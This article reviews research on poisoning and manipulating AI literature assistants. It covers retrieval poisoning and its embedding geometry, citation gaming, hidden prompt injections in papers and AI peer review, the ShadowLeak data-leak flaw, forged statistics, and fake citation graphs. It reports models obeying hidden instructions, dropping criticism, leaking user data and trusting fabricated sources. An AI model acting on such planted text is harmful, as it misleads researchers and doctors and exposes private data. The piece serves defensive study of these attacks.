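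The length of the questions probably explains some of the differences. MedQA questions are long patient histories averaging 177 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a short text added at the end changes them little. BioASQ questions average 17 tokens. Xian and colleagues suggest that length explains the high rates on PubMedQA, but by their own count its questions average only 24 tokens, so there must be other reasons as well.

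The results for the 225 combinations are also not all independent. For MedCPT and Contriever, 42 of the 50 rates on PubMed match those on StatPearls to two decimal places, although the two corpora contain different texts.

A smaller test on Australian legal questions, using Contriever and SPECTER, gave rates of 78 to 92 percent, so the weakness is not limited to medicine.

### How much the attacker has to know

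All these tests assume that the attacker knows the questions, if not their exact wording. Xian and colleagues argue that this is realistic because medical questions tend to follow standard patterns. To support this, they had GPT-4 invent 100 questions that doctors might ask and repeated the attack, which succeeded about 92 percent of the time with Contriever on PubMed. But they apparently planted a document for each invented question and then searched for that same question, so the test shows that the attack works on invented questions and provides little evidence that real doctors would ask them.

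Besides rewording the user's question, some research assistants search with keywords or sub-questions that the user never sees. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks became less effective when the system rewrote each question using the earlier conversation, because the planted texts matched the rewritten query less closely. An attacker could plant texts for many likely queries, but this takes more effort and is easier to notice.

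### The geometry of dense retrieval

A dense retriever can rank a note about Dutch clothing above a cardiology textbook for a question about heart disease because of how it compares embeddings. Many dense retrievers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Others use the dot product, which multiplies that cosine by the lengths of both embeddings.

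Xian and colleagues found that adding unrelated text to a question moves its embedding mostly at a right angle to the original. They call this property orthogonal augmentation. With *f* for the embedding, *q* for the question, *t* for the added text and *v* for the shift:

$$f(q + t) \approx f(q) + v, \quad \text{where } f(q) \cdot v \approx 0$$

Suppose that embeddings had only two dimensions instead of hundreds, and that the question's embedding was (1, 0), which has length 1. The attacker adds a text that shifts it by 0.8 at a right angle, to (1, 0.8). The cosine similarity between the question and the planted document is then:

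$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0.8}{1 \times \sqrt{1^2 + 0.8^2}} = \frac{1}{1.28} \approx 0.78$$

A genuine paper with a similarity of 0.60 would rank below the planted document. If the added text shifts the planted document's embedding by a length *s*, the document's similarity to the question is 1/√(1 + *s*²), so *s* would have to exceed 1.33 before the genuine paper ranked higher. The added text can be false or irrelevant, because the question at the start of the document keeps the similarity high.

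Ranking by dot product makes the attack even easier. In the example, the dot product stays at 1 however far the added text moves the embedding sideways, so the planted document keeps its full score. Zhang and colleagues found that systems using the dot product were more vulnerable than those using cosine similarity, especially when the attacker had access to the retriever.

For real shifts, Xian and colleagues measured average angles between 92 and 99 degrees with Contriever and MedCPT, rather than exactly 90, so the added text moves the embedding slightly away from the question. At 99 degrees, the similarity in the example would drop from 0.78 to 0.74, still well above 0.60.

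The genuine documents are also far from the questions. With MedCPT, the five textbook passages nearest to each question were at average angles of 41 to 53 degrees, or cosine similarities of about 0.75 to 0.60. With Contriever, the angles were around 70 degrees, or a similarity of about 0.34. A textbook passage explains a subject at length and rarely resembles an exam question, so a document that contains the question has a large advantage over genuine texts that only answer it.

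Legitimate papers can have the same advantage. Many medical papers have a question as their title, and OpenScholar attaches the title to every passage. A filter that removed passages resembling the user's question would also remove many of these papers' passages.

### A detector based on the same geometry

Xian and colleagues also built a detector for planted documents. Its operator first collects clean documents for the questions that need protection, and then measures how unusual each new document's embedding is in comparison. The measure is a version of the Mahalanobis distance, a standard tool in statistics:

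$$s(d) = (f(d) - \mu)^T \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (f(d) - \mu)$$

Here *μ* is the average embedding of the clean documents, and *Σ* describes how widely they spread in each direction. A document scores high if it differs from the average in a direction where clean documents hardly vary, even if the straight-line distance is small. The detector flags any document that scores higher than 95 percent of the clean ones.

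The new detector caught more than 95 percent of the planted documents in nearly all the tests, and more than 95 percent of PoisonedRAG's texts. A simpler filter based only on embedding length caught fewer than half with MedCPT and SPECTER. With Contriever it worked about as well as the new detector, probably because Contriever gives longer texts longer embeddings.

These rates are impressive, but the detector needs clean documents for every question it protects. An operator can collect them for a list of common questions about medicines, but hardly for everything researchers might ask. The threshold also flags about one clean document in twenty. If that rate held across OpenScholar's 234 million passages, the detector would raise nearly 12 million false alarms. The rate might be even higher for clean papers on other subjects, because they could look more unusual to the detector.

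Xian and colleagues did not design their attacks to evade the detector. The detector works because a question with a foreign text attached looks different from ordinary medical writing. A forged report of a sleeping pill trial, written like any other trial report, would probably look much more like the clean documents and might escape detection.

### What splitting and reranking change

Most of these experiments gave the retriever short texts and passed its top results straight to the model. Research assistants split papers into passages and rerank the candidates, and either step can make a planted document fail.

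Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how splitting a document into passages affects its similarity to the question. They divided the best passage's similarity by the whole document's. A ratio near 1 means that splitting barely lowered the similarity, and in their tests a passage needed about 0.70 to get past the reranker reliably. With the smallest passages tested, the median ratio for PoisonedRAG was 0.32, and none of its 100 documents reached 0.70. Two other attacks did about as badly.

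Nie and colleagues then designed an attack in which every passage makes sense by itself and answers the question. Its median was 0.81 with the smallest passages, and only 7 percent of the documents fell below 0.70. The main version assumes the attacker has practiced on open models similar to the target's, but the attacker doesn't need to know exactly how the target splits its documents.

An attacker can't rely on one false sentence in an otherwise ordinary scientific paper, because the search may never select the passage that contains it. But an abstract that clearly states a false conclusion is already short, coherent and to the point. Rerankers give such passages high scores, so they are better at removing clumsy attacks than well-written forgeries.

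In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed attacks through a whole system for recommending products, not research. They added text to product listings in seven ways, mostly to manipulate the models that read them, and then ran the retriever, the reranker and the recommending model in order. The listings had originally ranked sixth or tenth, and only the top ten went on to the reranker. About a fifth of those from tenth place dropped out at retrieval because the added text made them less similar to the shopper's query. Those from sixth place dropped out less often.

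The added text could also influence the reranker, which was a language model. In a separate test without the retrieval step, reranking raised the attacks' success rate by an average of 16.5 percentage points, although cutting the list to five afterwards reduced that gain. In the full system, attacks that used strings of optimised characters succeeded less than 2 percent of the time, while persuasive text written by a language model succeeded much more often.

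One of those persuasive attacks succeeded less often at each successive stage. *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compiles Yin and colleagues' results by stage. The altered listing survived dense retrieval in 98.5 percent of trials, remained after reranking in 72.5 percent, and appeared in the final recommendations in 59 percent. With keyword search instead of dense retrieval, the figures were 91, 62.5 and 48 percent.

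### Citation counts, journals and dates

Some literature tools also rank papers by signals other than their wording. OpenScholar and Consensus both use citation counts, and Consensus also uses recency and journal reputation. Google Scholar uses citations and place of publication.

These signals put a forger with a new paper in an unknown journal at a disadvantage, but people can manipulate them. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*. They created a fictional scientist and bought 50 citations for about $300 from a company that sells them. The citations appeared on the scientist's Google Scholar profile.

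The test proves that citations can be bought cheaply, but not that buying them would change an AI assistant's answer. Several assistants depend on Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which compile their own citation data. A bought citation counts there only if the index includes the citing paper and recognises the reference. Some bought citations would probably count, since sellers can place references in real journals. The chemistry review described earlier, with around a hundred suspicious references, may be an example.

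How much 50 citations would help depends on how many citations competing papers have and how the tool weighs them. OpenScholar's keyword search takes only the ten most-cited papers. On sleeping pills and falls, those probably have hundreds of citations each, so the search would exclude the forgery. On a neglected subject, 50 citations might be enough to rank first. If a tool scales citation counts logarithmically, so that each further citation adds less than the one before, a new paper with 50 citations would get about 63 percent as much credit as a paper with 500.

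A tool that favours recent papers boosts a new forgery while it still has no citations. Favouring recent papers makes sense because medical advice changes. Journal reputation is harder to acquire honestly, but a forger may be able to borrow it through a hijacked journal.

Manipulating rankings can do harm even when no paper is false. Qian and colleagues treat it as a separate kind of attack, in which an attacker changes which sources appear, or their order, without changing the facts. A pill's maker could buy citations for several genuine but weak studies that found no added risk of falls from the pill. If those studies rose far enough to push a better study out of Consensus's top 20, the assistant would cite only real papers and still give a misleading answer.

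Chatbots that search the web can also receive suggestions from a website's owner through llms.txt, a file that describes the site for AI systems and lists recommended links. When Qian and colleagues gave a model llms.txt files with hostile content, it adopted the attacker's suggestion in at least 21 of 24 responses. But very few assistants seem to read the file for now. Qian and colleagues also cite a test of 15 AI tools in which none requested it in 45 trials, and Google states that its search ignores the file for ranking.

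## Hidden instructions inside papers

A paper that gets through retrieval and reranking reaches the language model as text, and the model may obey instructions in that text as if the user had given them. Attacks that exploit this are called indirect prompt injection. A few sentences telling the model how to treat the paper might be enough, and the rest of the paper can be genuine, so the attacker doesn't have to forge a trial of the sleeping pill.

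### Why a model may obey a document

An assistant sends the language model the instructions from the assistant's developer, the user's question and the retrieved passages, in that order, as one sequence of text. Markers separate the parts, but the model processes them all in the same way. Because its developers have trained it to follow instructions, it may also follow those hidden in a retrieved passage. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) traces this weakness to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, because it can't reliably tell instructions from data. Developers also train models to give the user's instructions priority over anything in a document. This helps, but it can fail when a document uses wording that the training didn't cover.

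Hidden instructions were used elsewhere before they appeared in scientific papers. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, says they became prominent in March 2023, when the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot produce false information. Job applicants soon tried the same technique on software that screens résumés.

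PDFs suit this kind of attack because the text that software extracts can differ from the text a reader sees. White text on a white page and text too small to notice are both hidden from readers, but extraction software collects them. A subtler method is to alter the font. The file stores a code for each character, and the font determines which shape appears for that code, so a page can display a harmless copyright notice while the stored characters spell out an instruction.

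### Eighteen papers on arXiv

In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden text in 17 arXiv preprints instructing any language model that reviewed them to be favourable. Lin searched arXiv for similar phrases on 7 July and found 18 papers. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained a detailed outline of the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. The Brazilian magazine article *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações* (Superinteressante) reports that the papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and that one hidden text was 186 words long.

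The idea of hiding instructions in papers seems to have spread by copying. Superinteressante traces it to a November 2024 social media post in which a researcher at the chip company Nvidia suggested hidden instructions as protection against harsh AI reviews. Lin found the same few texts repeated almost word for word, which fits that account.

Lin also searched four other preprint servers, including medRxiv for medicine, and Google Scholar for published papers, but found nothing. The count of 18 is a minimum, because authors could have hidden an instruction in the version they sent for review and deleted it before posting the preprint, in which case the searches would have missed it.

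Some authors admitted that the practice was inappropriate and planned to withdraw their papers. Others called it a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a real trap would make the model do something recognisable that didn't benefit the author, whereas all 18 papers contained instructions to praise the work.

Conference organisers have since set real traps for reviewers who use language models. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, directing language models to include certain phrases in the review. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reported that ICML caught about 2 percent of authors, who also had to act as reviewers, and rejected their papers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reported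 that NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, also hid instructions in papers later that year. One reviewer, Sören Auer, found an instruction because he had converted the PDF to a Word document. He blamed the paper's authors and initially rejected the paper, according to The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy*.

The ICML trap is also the best evidence that hidden instructions work outside the laboratory. Hundreds of reviewers submitted text written by a model that had followed an instruction they hadn't noticed. The success rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many other reviewers used a model that ignored the instruction or deleted the phrases before submitting. Adding a stock phrase is also much more innocuous than praising a bad paper, so a model might do the first and refuse the second.

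By November 2026, hidden instructions had also turned up in journals. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) covered examples in published papers, and on the same day the publisher Taylor & Francis announced that it had retracted one such paper from a biomedical engineering journal. According to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*, the authors confirmed that they had put the instruction in a revised manuscript. Readers spotted it after publication, so it had got past the journal's editors and production staff and entered the literature that assistants search.

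### What happened when researchers tested it on AI reviewers

Most measurements of hidden instructions in papers come from peer review, where a model reads one paper and scores it. Collu and colleagues first tested wording from the arXiv papers. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for five reviews each of two papers that the conference ICLR had rejected, then added the hidden instruction and asked for five more. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other, and the model still listed weaknesses. The researchers then wrote their own, stronger instructions, which generally succeeded with ChatGPT on 26 rejected papers.

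In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested hidden instructions in 1,441 ICLR and NeurIPS papers, with GPT-5-mini as the reviewer. A general instruction to be positive raised the mean rating from 6.86 to 7.21 out of 10 and hardly changed the topics the reviews covered. With an instruction aimed at the score itself, GPT-5-mini gave 30 percent of papers a perfect 10, a rating it had never given without the instruction. The older GPT-4o-mini gave a 10 to about 57 percent of papers.

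Two months later, *Give a Positive Review Only* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four of the arXiv instructions on 100 ICLR submissions. Each model reviewed every version three times. The most effective instruction for each model raised the mean rating by 1.24 points with GPT-5, 1.91 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.80 with DeepSeek's chat model, bringing DeepSeek's average to 9.86. But the instruction that worked best on DeepSeek's model raised GPT-5's ratings by only 0.20 points.

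Zhou and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the instruction up to three times in response to the reviews. This raised the ratings from Gemini and DeepSeek to nearly 10 and those from GPT-5 to about 7. These figures slightly overstate the effect because the researchers recorded the highest rating from any round.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, May 2026) is the widest comparison of models. It tested 12 models on 898 papers, using an altered font to disguise the instruction. For each model, it counted how many of the papers rated below 8 without the instruction received a higher rating with it. The table shows six of the models.

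| Model | NeurIPS 2022 papers | ICLR 2023 papers | ICLR 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 13% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55% | 59% | 12% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 92% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 73% | 74% |

Li and colleagues stress how well the GPT-5 family resisted, but Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well in their results. The rates for the most resistant models may also partly reflect chance, since any rise in rating counts and a model doesn't always rate the same paper the same way.

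Of these papers, 71 percent reached a rating of 8, roughly a clear acceptance, with Gemini 3 Flash, and 2 percent did with GPT-5.4. This comparison is less fair because GPT-5.4 initially rated nearly every paper below 8, presumably including many very weak ones, while Gemini 3 Flash rated only 13 to 44 percent of papers that low, depending on the conference.

Results from PaperGuard, a benchmark from June 2026, suggest the opposite. In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark using 1,136 papers from ICLR and F1000Research, a publishing platform that covers many sciences. They drew each instruction at random from a set of 12 and counted an attack as successful if the overall score rose by at least one point out of ten. Attacks succeeded 80 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 72 percent with GPT-4o and 68 percent with GPT-4.1.

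The attacks mostly worked by removing criticism. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, reviews lost an average of 2.6 negative comments and gained 1.1 positive ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that stronger models are easier to manipulate because they follow instructions better. The lowest attack success rate, 46 percent, came from a small model that often failed to produce a usable review.

PaperGuard's rates are hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues state that an attacker can change only the paper, but their formula for the text attack adds the instruction to the reviewing prompt, which is the reviewer's own request to the model. If the experiments followed the formula, the models were probably much more likely to follow the instruction than if it had been in the paper.

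*Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (2026), a smaller experiment published in JAMA Network Open, used one urology paper in four versions, three of them with a deliberate flaw. Three models reviewed each version under neutral and strict instructions, 30 times per condition. A preprint of what appears to be the same study, *Invisible Text Injection* by Choi and colleagues (2025), reports that acceptance rose from 0 to nearly 100 percent and that the models became worse at finding flaws. The models were Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, all small and old. Because the experiment tested only one paper, the 30 repetitions make the results precise for that paper but provide little evidence about others.

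### Why the results differ so much

Newer models are generally harder to manipulate with simple instructions. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, ran about 40,000 grading trials on 72 student papers and 72 research papers from the preprint server SSRN. Hidden instructions to award full marks raised GPT-4o mini's scores by nearly 20 percentage points. Scores from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 barely changed, but Gemini 3 Pro's changed by more than 10 points in some conditions with the longer research papers.

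Differences between the experiments probably matter more than differences between the models, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed four times out of five in PaperGuard, while Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, from the same company and generation, resisted well elsewhere. Wanjura and colleagues tested two plain instructions and warn that more sophisticated ones might work better. PaperGuard's 12 instructions were more varied, and some were disguised. Zhou and colleagues think GPT-5 learned in training to recognise the most notorious phrases, which would explain why it resisted an instruction that contained them but followed one that looked like ordinary reviewing guidelines.

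The studies also measure different things. A mean rise of 0.35 is small, but it could include large changes for some papers. ICLR's scale goes from 6 straight to 8, so a mean rise of about that size could come from one paper in six moving from 6 to 8 while the other scores stayed the same. That change might be the difference between rejection and acceptance, and each paper that moved would count as a success in PaperGuard's success rate.

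How much a hidden instruction can improve a review also depends on how favorable the review would have been without it. GPT-4o already gave the rejected papers in Collu and colleagues' study ratings of 8 or more, so their ratings could rise little further. Keuper's *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews* (2025) reports acceptance rates of up to 100 percent under attack, but also finds that many models recommend acceptance more than 95 percent of the time even without an attack. The acceptance rate in the urology study started at zero, so it had the most room to rise.

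The user's request can also outweigh the hidden text. In Lin's informal test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly requested a negative review.

The low figures are probably more accurate for a current flagship model facing a crude instruction copied from the internet. They don't apply if the attacker first tries several versions on the model, or if the assistant runs on a small model to save money.

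### From one paper to a search of many

None of these experiments tested an assistant that searches the literature. An AI reviewer always receives the whole paper, including any hidden text. A search assistant often has only the abstract, in which case it never sees an instruction buried in the PDF. Assistants that split papers into passages read the instruction only if they retrieve the passage that contains it. This offers some protection, but the retrieval experiments described earlier give little reason to rely on it, because planted texts often ranked highly even with irrelevant material attached. A deep research agent that opens the whole PDF does not have this protection.

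The hidden instruction then competes with passages from perhaps twenty other papers. An order to write a positive review is hardly relevant to a question about sleeping pills and falls, so the instructions already on arXiv may have no effect on a model answering one. An attacker targeting assistants would write a different instruction, perhaps to treat one paper as decisive or to leave out studies that contradict it. The peer-review experiments didn't measure how well such instructions work. The closest evidence is Yin and colleagues' experiment with product recommendations, in which persuasive wording often succeeded against competing listings.

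Tasks that handle papers one at a time are much more like peer review. Researchers use language models to summarise a single PDF, extract results into a table, or screen papers for a systematic review, a study that gathers all the evidence on a question according to fixed rules. A screening tool applies a list of criteria to each paper and returns a verdict, which is nearly what the graders in Wanjura and colleagues' study did. That study's results are therefore the best available guide to screening, including its warning about small models, which are tempting to use when there are 10,000 abstracts to screen. Here too, screening abstracts alone is safer than screening PDFs.

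PaperGuard found that injected instructions mainly suppress criticism, which is the most worrying result for summaries. An editor would find a review that lists no weaknesses odd, but a doctor has no reason to check a summary that leaves out a trial's high dropout rate, because it looks like any other summary.

Lawyers have run into the same problem with summaries of court documents. Techdirt, a technology blog, reported in August 2026 on a litigant who had hidden instructions in court filings. It also quoted the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel, who had warned a year earlier that a summarising tool reads a document's entire text layer, including text the judge can't see. When lawyers tested this, some models pointed out the hidden text, but others didn't. Wanjura and colleagues found that the frontier models usually resisted an injection but mentioned it in only 1.4 percent of trials, so the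 lack of a warning doesn't show that a paper is clean.

Hidden instructions can also make an agent leak the user's private data. In September 2025 the security company Radware disclosed such a flaw, which it named ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's deep research agent. An attacker could email hidden instructions to a user who had connected their email account to the agent. When the user later asked the agent to go through the inbox, it would collect personal details and send them to an outside server in a web request. The user didn't have to click on anything, and security software on the user's network couldn't detect the request because it came from OpenAI's servers. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware made it public. Papers can also carry a stranger's instructions, so an agent that reads them alongside a laboratory's unpublished results could leak those results in a similar way.

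### Reading the page as a person sees it

One defence is to give the model a picture of each page instead of the extracted text. Zhou and colleagues note that their attack would fail against this defence, because white text doesn't show up in the picture. An altered font should fail as well, since the model would see the same harmless notice a human reader sees. Rephrasing the instruction doesn't help the attacker, because the defence doesn't depend on recognising suspicious wording.

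Converting pages into pictures does not protect against an instruction in plain sight, which few people would notice in the middle of a long appendix. It also exposes the model to manipulated images. Zhao and colleagues changed the pixels of figures too slightly for people to notice, and this raised the total of eight review scores by 9 to 14 points out of a possible 80. Those were white-box attacks on three small open models, so they show what is possible in principle more than what an outsider could do to a commercial product. Converting every page of a corpus as large as OpenScholar's into pictures and having a model read them would also take far more computing than processing text.

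Lin recommends a less demanding check for journals, which would also suit search index operators. Software extracts a paper's text, separately reads the text from a picture of the page, and compares the two. A large mismatch suggests the file contains words readers can't see. The check needs to run only once per paper. It would raise some false alarms because software misreads equations and small print, and some PDFs contain invisible text for good reasons, such as the searchable layer in a scanned article.

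### Scanning for injected passages

The other approach is to look for the instructions themselves. Zhao and colleagues compared several detectors on equal numbers of clean papers, papers with familiar attacks, and papers with attacks the detectors had no examples of. A commercial moderation filter found none of the attacks, which is unsurprising because it was designed to catch harmful content, and a request for a good review isn't harmful in that sense. A language model asked to judge whole papers flagged every paper, including the clean ones, so it was useless as a detector.

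Their own detector splits the paper into small pieces, finds those most similar to known attacks, and uses a language model to judge whether each of those is an instruction or only discusses one. It caught 93 percent of the attacks and flagged no clean papers. It also caught all 17 of the arXiv papers on Lin's list that the researchers could obtain, while GPT-4o caught 11 when asked to judge the papers directly.

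The detector's perfect score on real papers is less impressive because the 18 papers on Lin's list contain only six different hidden texts, and the detector works by comparing text with known examples. It would be useful for screening out copies of instructions already in circulation.

Zhou and colleagues tried asking the AI reviewer to look for manipulation before giving a score. DeepSeek's model detected 99 of 100 attacks, and its average rating fell from 10 to 7.27, close to the 7.06 it had given the clean papers. But this average hid large errors. Twenty-five papers still scored more than 1.5 points too high, and 17 scored more than 1.5 points too low, as if the model had applied a penalty for the manipulation.

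It worked better to have a separate detector remove the injected text first, so that the reviewer saw only the cleaned paper. The detector found 97 percent of the attacks, only three papers remained well above their original ratings, and none ended up well below. An assistant could clean every document this way before its main model reads it, but this would require an extra model call per document. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this version against an attacker who knew about it, but when they tested the simpler version that way, its detection rate fell from 99 to 24 percent.

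## Whether assistants recognise false papers and datasets

Software can search a paper for hidden instructions because they look different from the science around them. A false finding is harder to detect because it may be an ordinary sentence in an abstract or a column of altered numbers. The model has to assess whether the finding is true, and the attack succeeds only if the model accepts it. Models already contain some of the knowledge needed for this assessment, but in experiments they seldom use it unless told what to check.

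### False passages in the search results

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, tested five models with POTEMKIN, a program that intercepts the results from an AI agent's search tools and replaces some of them with false ones in the usual format. An attacker who ran a connector could do the same, but one who could only publish documents would first have to get the search tools to retrieve them. POTEMKIN doesn't test whether that would work.

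In one half of the study, the agents judged whether claims were true or false. The 150 claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection for testing fact-checking systems, and were about general matters, such as what New Zealand's abortion law permits, rather than research findings. Each search returned ten passages, of which one, three or five were planted. Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote the planted passages, so no agent judged its own writing.

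The table shows the share of verdicts that were wrong. It leaves out cases in which the agent declined to give a verdict.

| Model | No planted passages | 1 in 10 | 3 in 10 | 5 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 29.3% | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.4% | 33.3% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 37.3% | 54.7% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7% | 34.7% | 50.7% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.8% | 71.1% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
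| Overall | 7.9% | 40.2% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

The first planted passage raised the overall rate by 32 points, two more added about 16, and another two added only 2. Claude's rate fell when the number of planted passages rose from three to five, possibly because it declined to answer more often when the evidence conflicted.

These results look worse than those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that adding a few true texts made PoisonedRAG much less successful. In POTEMKIN, the agents got 40 percent of their verdicts wrong even when nine of the ten passages were untouched. But the tasks differ. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model gave one particular false answer, while a true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, which an unsure model will often give. The untouched passages in POTEMKIN may also have had little to do with the claim.

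All five models are now old, so Zhan and colleagues repeated the test on five newer ones, with half the passages planted. The average share of wrong verdicts fell from 58 to 43 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 26 percent, and GPT-5.2 had 39 percent. The newer models are better, but even the best is still wrong too often to be much use for fact-checking.

### Neutral prose, hedged claims and impossible numbers

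Zhan and colleagues tested planted passages in three styles: a formal one with citations and statistics, a neutral one like a news agency report, and an informal one full of rumour. The neutral style misled each of the five original models most, although the researchers had expected the formal style to be the most convincing. Overall, 55 percent of verdicts were wrong with the neutral style, compared with 42 percent with the formal style and 37 percent with the informal style.

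They suggest that training has made models less likely to accept text that is too overtly persuasive. Another possible explanation is that the neutral versions stated the false claim more plainly, since rewriting a passage in another style changes more than its tone. Either way, the result helps forgers, because medical abstracts are already written in a similarly neutral style.

Scientists also hedge, writing that results "suggest" something rather than "prove" it. Zhan and colleagues tested whether hedging makes models less likely to accept a claim. They wrote pairs of claims that were almost equally long and differed only in whether the wording was hedged or confident. The models rejected 14.5 percent of the true claims in the hedged wording and 6.8 percent in the confident wording. The wording made little difference for false claims, of which the models accepted 43 percent when hedged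 and 46 percent when confident.

Zhan and colleagues call this the "punishment of honesty" and warn that attackers could suppress a true claim by hedging it. But the percentages correspond to roughly ten errors with hedged wording and five without, from only about 15 claims per model in each group, so the difference could easily be chance. The whole increase came from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o rejected no true claims in either wording, Claude did equally badly with both, and Qwen did slightly better with the hedged ones. If the difference is real, a genuine paper that hedges its findings on sleeping pills and falls would be at a disadvantage against a forged one that claims certainty.

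Much more data exists on precise statistics, another sign of quality. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, ran over a million trials on six models, including three from the Claude 4.5 family and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In each trial, the model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of a number, such as how many customers a company keeps. The model then gave its own estimate. In the most revealing trials, one source disagreed with the other three and supported its figure with statistics that its study could not have produced.

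In one example, the other sources put customer retention at about 82 percent, while an analyst put it at 49 percent with a 95 percent confidence interval from 48.97 to 49.03. Such an interval shows how far chance in the sampling could have moved the result. For a sample of 2,400 customers, its width should be about:

$$2 \times 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.49 \times 0.51}{2400}} \approx 0.04$$

That is 4 percentage points, and the analyst's interval was 0.06 points wide. When the models reviewed a claim with this kind of error by itself, they identified the error at least 95 percent of the time.

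Pradhan and Goley measured how far the analyst moved the model's estimate with an index. With *ŷ* for the model's estimate, *a* for the analyst's figure and *c* for the average of the others:

$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

The index is 0 if the model sides with the majority (82 percent) and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure (49 percent). Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed the error, remarking that the interval was suspiciously narrow, but still recommended giving the analysis significant weight and estimated 52 to 55 percent. The midpoint of that range gives an index of (53.5 − 82)/(49 − 82), or 0.86.

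In the retention trials, the three Claude models questioned the impossible interval 15 to 29 percent of the time. When they did question it, they still endorsed the source in about half to three-quarters of cases. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that separates misjudging a source's reliability from judging it correctly but failing to use that judgement. Sonnet's answer is a clear example of the second failure.

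Some of the analyst's influence was justified, since it's reasonable to prefer a source that explains its method. When the dissenting source gave a plausible description of its method but no statistics, the models picked it as the most credible 62 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 7 to 36 percent when it made a bare claim. The models' mistake was to give the source even more weight when it added impossible statistics. This increase was about 74 percent as large as the increase from valid statistics. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception, because it picked the source 97 percent of the time without statistics and 84 percent of the time with impossible ones. Technical jargon from the wrong field had almost no effect on most models.

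The models' skill at spotting errors also depended on the error. In a disease survey with an implausibly high correlation, five of the six models found the problem at least 75 percent of the time, but GPT-5.4 found it 20 percent of the time. In a marketing study with a p-value smaller than its method could produce, no model found the error more than 23 percent of the time. Every model also criticised all the sound claims when asked to review them, so an objection alone is weak evidence that a claim is false.

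Pradhan and Goley examined two open models to find out why models don't use this knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to tell valid numbers from impossible ones based on the models' internal activity, using one subject for training and another for testing. The classifiers' average scores were 0.87 and 0.88 when the model read the claim alone, but 0.52 and 0.56 when the same claim appeared in the four-source chat, where 0.5 is guessing. A classifier for whether the method sounded appropriate still worked in the chat. So a signal that could expose the fabrication seems to disappear when the model combines sources, as a research assistant does for nearly every question.

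Asking the models to think critically made almost no difference. A checklist naming the exact errors to look for did more, but Pradhan and Goley conclude that it only made models sceptical of everything. That seems too harsh on the stronger models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, whose trust fell much more for impossible statistics than for valid ones. With the checklist, Opus 4.5's index fell from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones. GPT-5.4's fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics and from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. The three smaller models didn't benefit, and a real user wouldn't know in advance which errors to list.

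### Fake papers in a real citation graph

The other half of the POTEMKIN study is much closer to what a literature assistant does. Zhan and colleagues copied part of Semantic Scholar's citation graph, containing 9,878 genuine papers, and added fake papers that cited one another in a circle. The agents had to write a literature review on a subject such as the most influential papers on Adam, a standard method for training neural networks. They had up to ten steps to search for papers, open them and look up their references.

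Searches returned a fake survey alongside genuine papers. The survey's references led to other fake papers, which led back to the survey after two, three or five steps. The table shows how often each agent opened a fake paper, first in all runs and then only in runs where it opened at least one paper and followed at least one reference.

| Model | All runs | Runs that followed references |
|---|---|---|
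| Llama 3 70B | 5.6% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.7% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96.1% | 98.0% |

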